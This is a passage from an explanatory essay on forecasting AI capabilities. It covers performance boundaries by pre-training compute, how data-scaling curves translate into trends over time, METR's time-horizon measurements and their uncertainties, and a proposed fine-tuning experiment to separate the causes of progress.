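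In a longer and more encouraging check, Zhang and colleagues evaluated 2,400 further models released up to March 2026 and found that the boundaries still held for most tasks. The main exception was mathematics, where the boundary kept rising, mostly for models with a lot of pre-training compute.

They also estimated boundaries by model size. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the attainable score rose from 3% to 94% on hard mathematics between the earliest and latest models in their collection, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. These gains reflect both better methods and more compute, because newer models of a given size tend to be trained on more text.

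Such a boundary gives an outside estimate of a data curve's ceiling $A$, which developers often cannot determine from their own measurements. If the best models with similar pre-training compute have reached 55% on a test, a fitted curve that passes 80% needs an explanation. Later models can still exceed the boundary, because it is based only on the methods and data people have used so far. In mathematics, a ceiling taken from models released a year earlier would probably have been too low.

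### From data curves to trends over time

A data curve has no dates on it. To turn it into a trend over time, a forecaster also needs to know how fast the data grows:

$$\frac{dP}{dt}=\frac{dP}{d\log_2 D}\times\frac{d\log_2 D}{dt}.$$

The gain per year is the gain per doubling of the data multiplied by the number of doublings per year. On a log-linear curve the gain per doubling is a constant $b$. If the data grows by a fixed factor $g$ each year, so that $D=D_0g^t$, then

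$$P(t)=P(0)+b\,t\log_2 g,$$

which is a straight line in time. Diminishing returns per example and exponential growth in examples cancel out. If the data grew by a fixed amount each year instead, progress would slow down.

A curve steeper than log-linear gives accelerating progress for the same growth in data. For a power law in accuracy, $P=cD^k$, the score becomes $P(0)\,g^{kt}$, which is exponential in time until it nears a ceiling. The table compares a log-linear curve that gains 4 points per doubling with a power law that multiplies the score by 1.2 per doubling:

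| Data curve | Growth of the data | Data after 4 years | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear | doubles every year | 16 times | 20% | 24% | 28% | 32% | 36% |
| Power law | doubles every year | 16 times | 20% | 24% | 28.8% | 34.6% | 41.5% |
| Log-linear | speeds up | 41 times | 20% | 24% | 28.8% | 34.6% | 41.5% |
| Power law | slows down | 9 times | 20% | 24% | 28% | 32% | 36% |

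The second and third rows have identical scores in every year, and so do the first and fourth. Someone who saw only the scores and dates could not tell whether accelerating progress came from a steeper data curve or from data that grew faster and faster, and could not identify the cause of steady progress either.

The distinction matters for forecasts. If the data kept doubling every year after year 4, the score in the second row would rise by about 8 points in the next year, and the score in the third row by only 4.

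### METR's time horizons

The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the growth in time horizons from 2019 to 2025 at a little less than two doublings a year. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours.

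Log-linear growth in skill can produce exponential growth in the horizon, so exponential growth doesn't prove that returns are steeper than log-linear. Suppose that a model's log-odds of success equal its skill minus the task's difficulty, that skill rises by 0.3 with each doubling of the data, and that difficulty rises by 0.6 with each doubling of the time a person needs. The horizon is the task length at which skill and difficulty are equal, so it doubles with every two doublings of the data. If the data quadruples each year, skill rises by 0.6 each year and the horizon doubles.

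The calculation assumes that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that it fails for short tasks. Difficulty for the models barely changed between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then rose fairly evenly. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. Steady growth in skill would make progress on METR's plot temporarily speed up as models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range, even if nothing about their training had changed.

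The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Multiplying every horizon by the same number leaves the doubling time unchanged, but an error that grew with task length would change it. ErnestScribbler notes that the available data cannot rule out one such error, because METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks.

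The newest models have become difficult to measure. Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon, which is wide because the suite had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR has changed the tasks in response. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an original suite from March 2025 and a larger successor. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest update, from November 2026. That update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

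Some capabilities in the update were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where success depended on judgment. The models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and is harder to apply elsewhere. A forecaster who extends the coding trend to research or management is therefore assuming that the same training methods will work there.

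### Why a time trend cannot reveal the data curve

Even perfect measurements of the horizon would not show how it depends on fine-tuning data. Between one model and the next, developers change the base model, the fine-tuning data, the reinforcement learning, the software around the agent and the compute it may use. If each of these contributes a steady amount per year, the yearly growth in the logarithm of the horizon is their sum:

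$$\frac{d\log_2 H}{dt}=b_1g_1+b_2g_2+\dots+b_ng_n.$$

Here $g_i$ is the growth rate of input $i$ in doublings per year, and $b_i$ is the number of horizon doublings per doubling of that input. The plot shows only the total growth from all inputs. Suppose the horizon doubles twice a year and fine-tuning data quadruples each year. If data caused all of the growth, each doubling of the data would double the horizon. If data caused a quarter of it, each doubling would lengthen the horizon by only 19%. A developer who kept the same base model and bought sixteen times as much data would expect the horizon to grow sixteenfold in the first case and twofold in the second.

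A change in the trend over time is also hard to interpret. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it historically has, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guesses that AI's contribution to the work explains perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, faster research can bend a time trend upward while every data curve stays log-linear. On such a curve, if data or other inputs double twice as many times per year, the yearly gain is twice as large but the gain per doubling is unchanged.

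Separating the causes takes an experiment. A developer could take four base models released over several years and fine-tune each on the same nested sets of 1,000 to 64,000 examples, doubling the size each time, for a total of 28 runs before any repeats. Plotting each base model's scores against the amount of data would give its data curve. Comparing the base models at a fixed amount of data would show the gain from better base models, including the effect of any practice they have already had.

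If the four curves were parallel on a suitable scale, such as log-odds, the developer could probably place the next base model's curve with only one or two runs. If the slopes differed, the developer would have to forecast the next slope from the four earlier ones, and competing formulas can fit four slopes as easily as four points on a single data curve.
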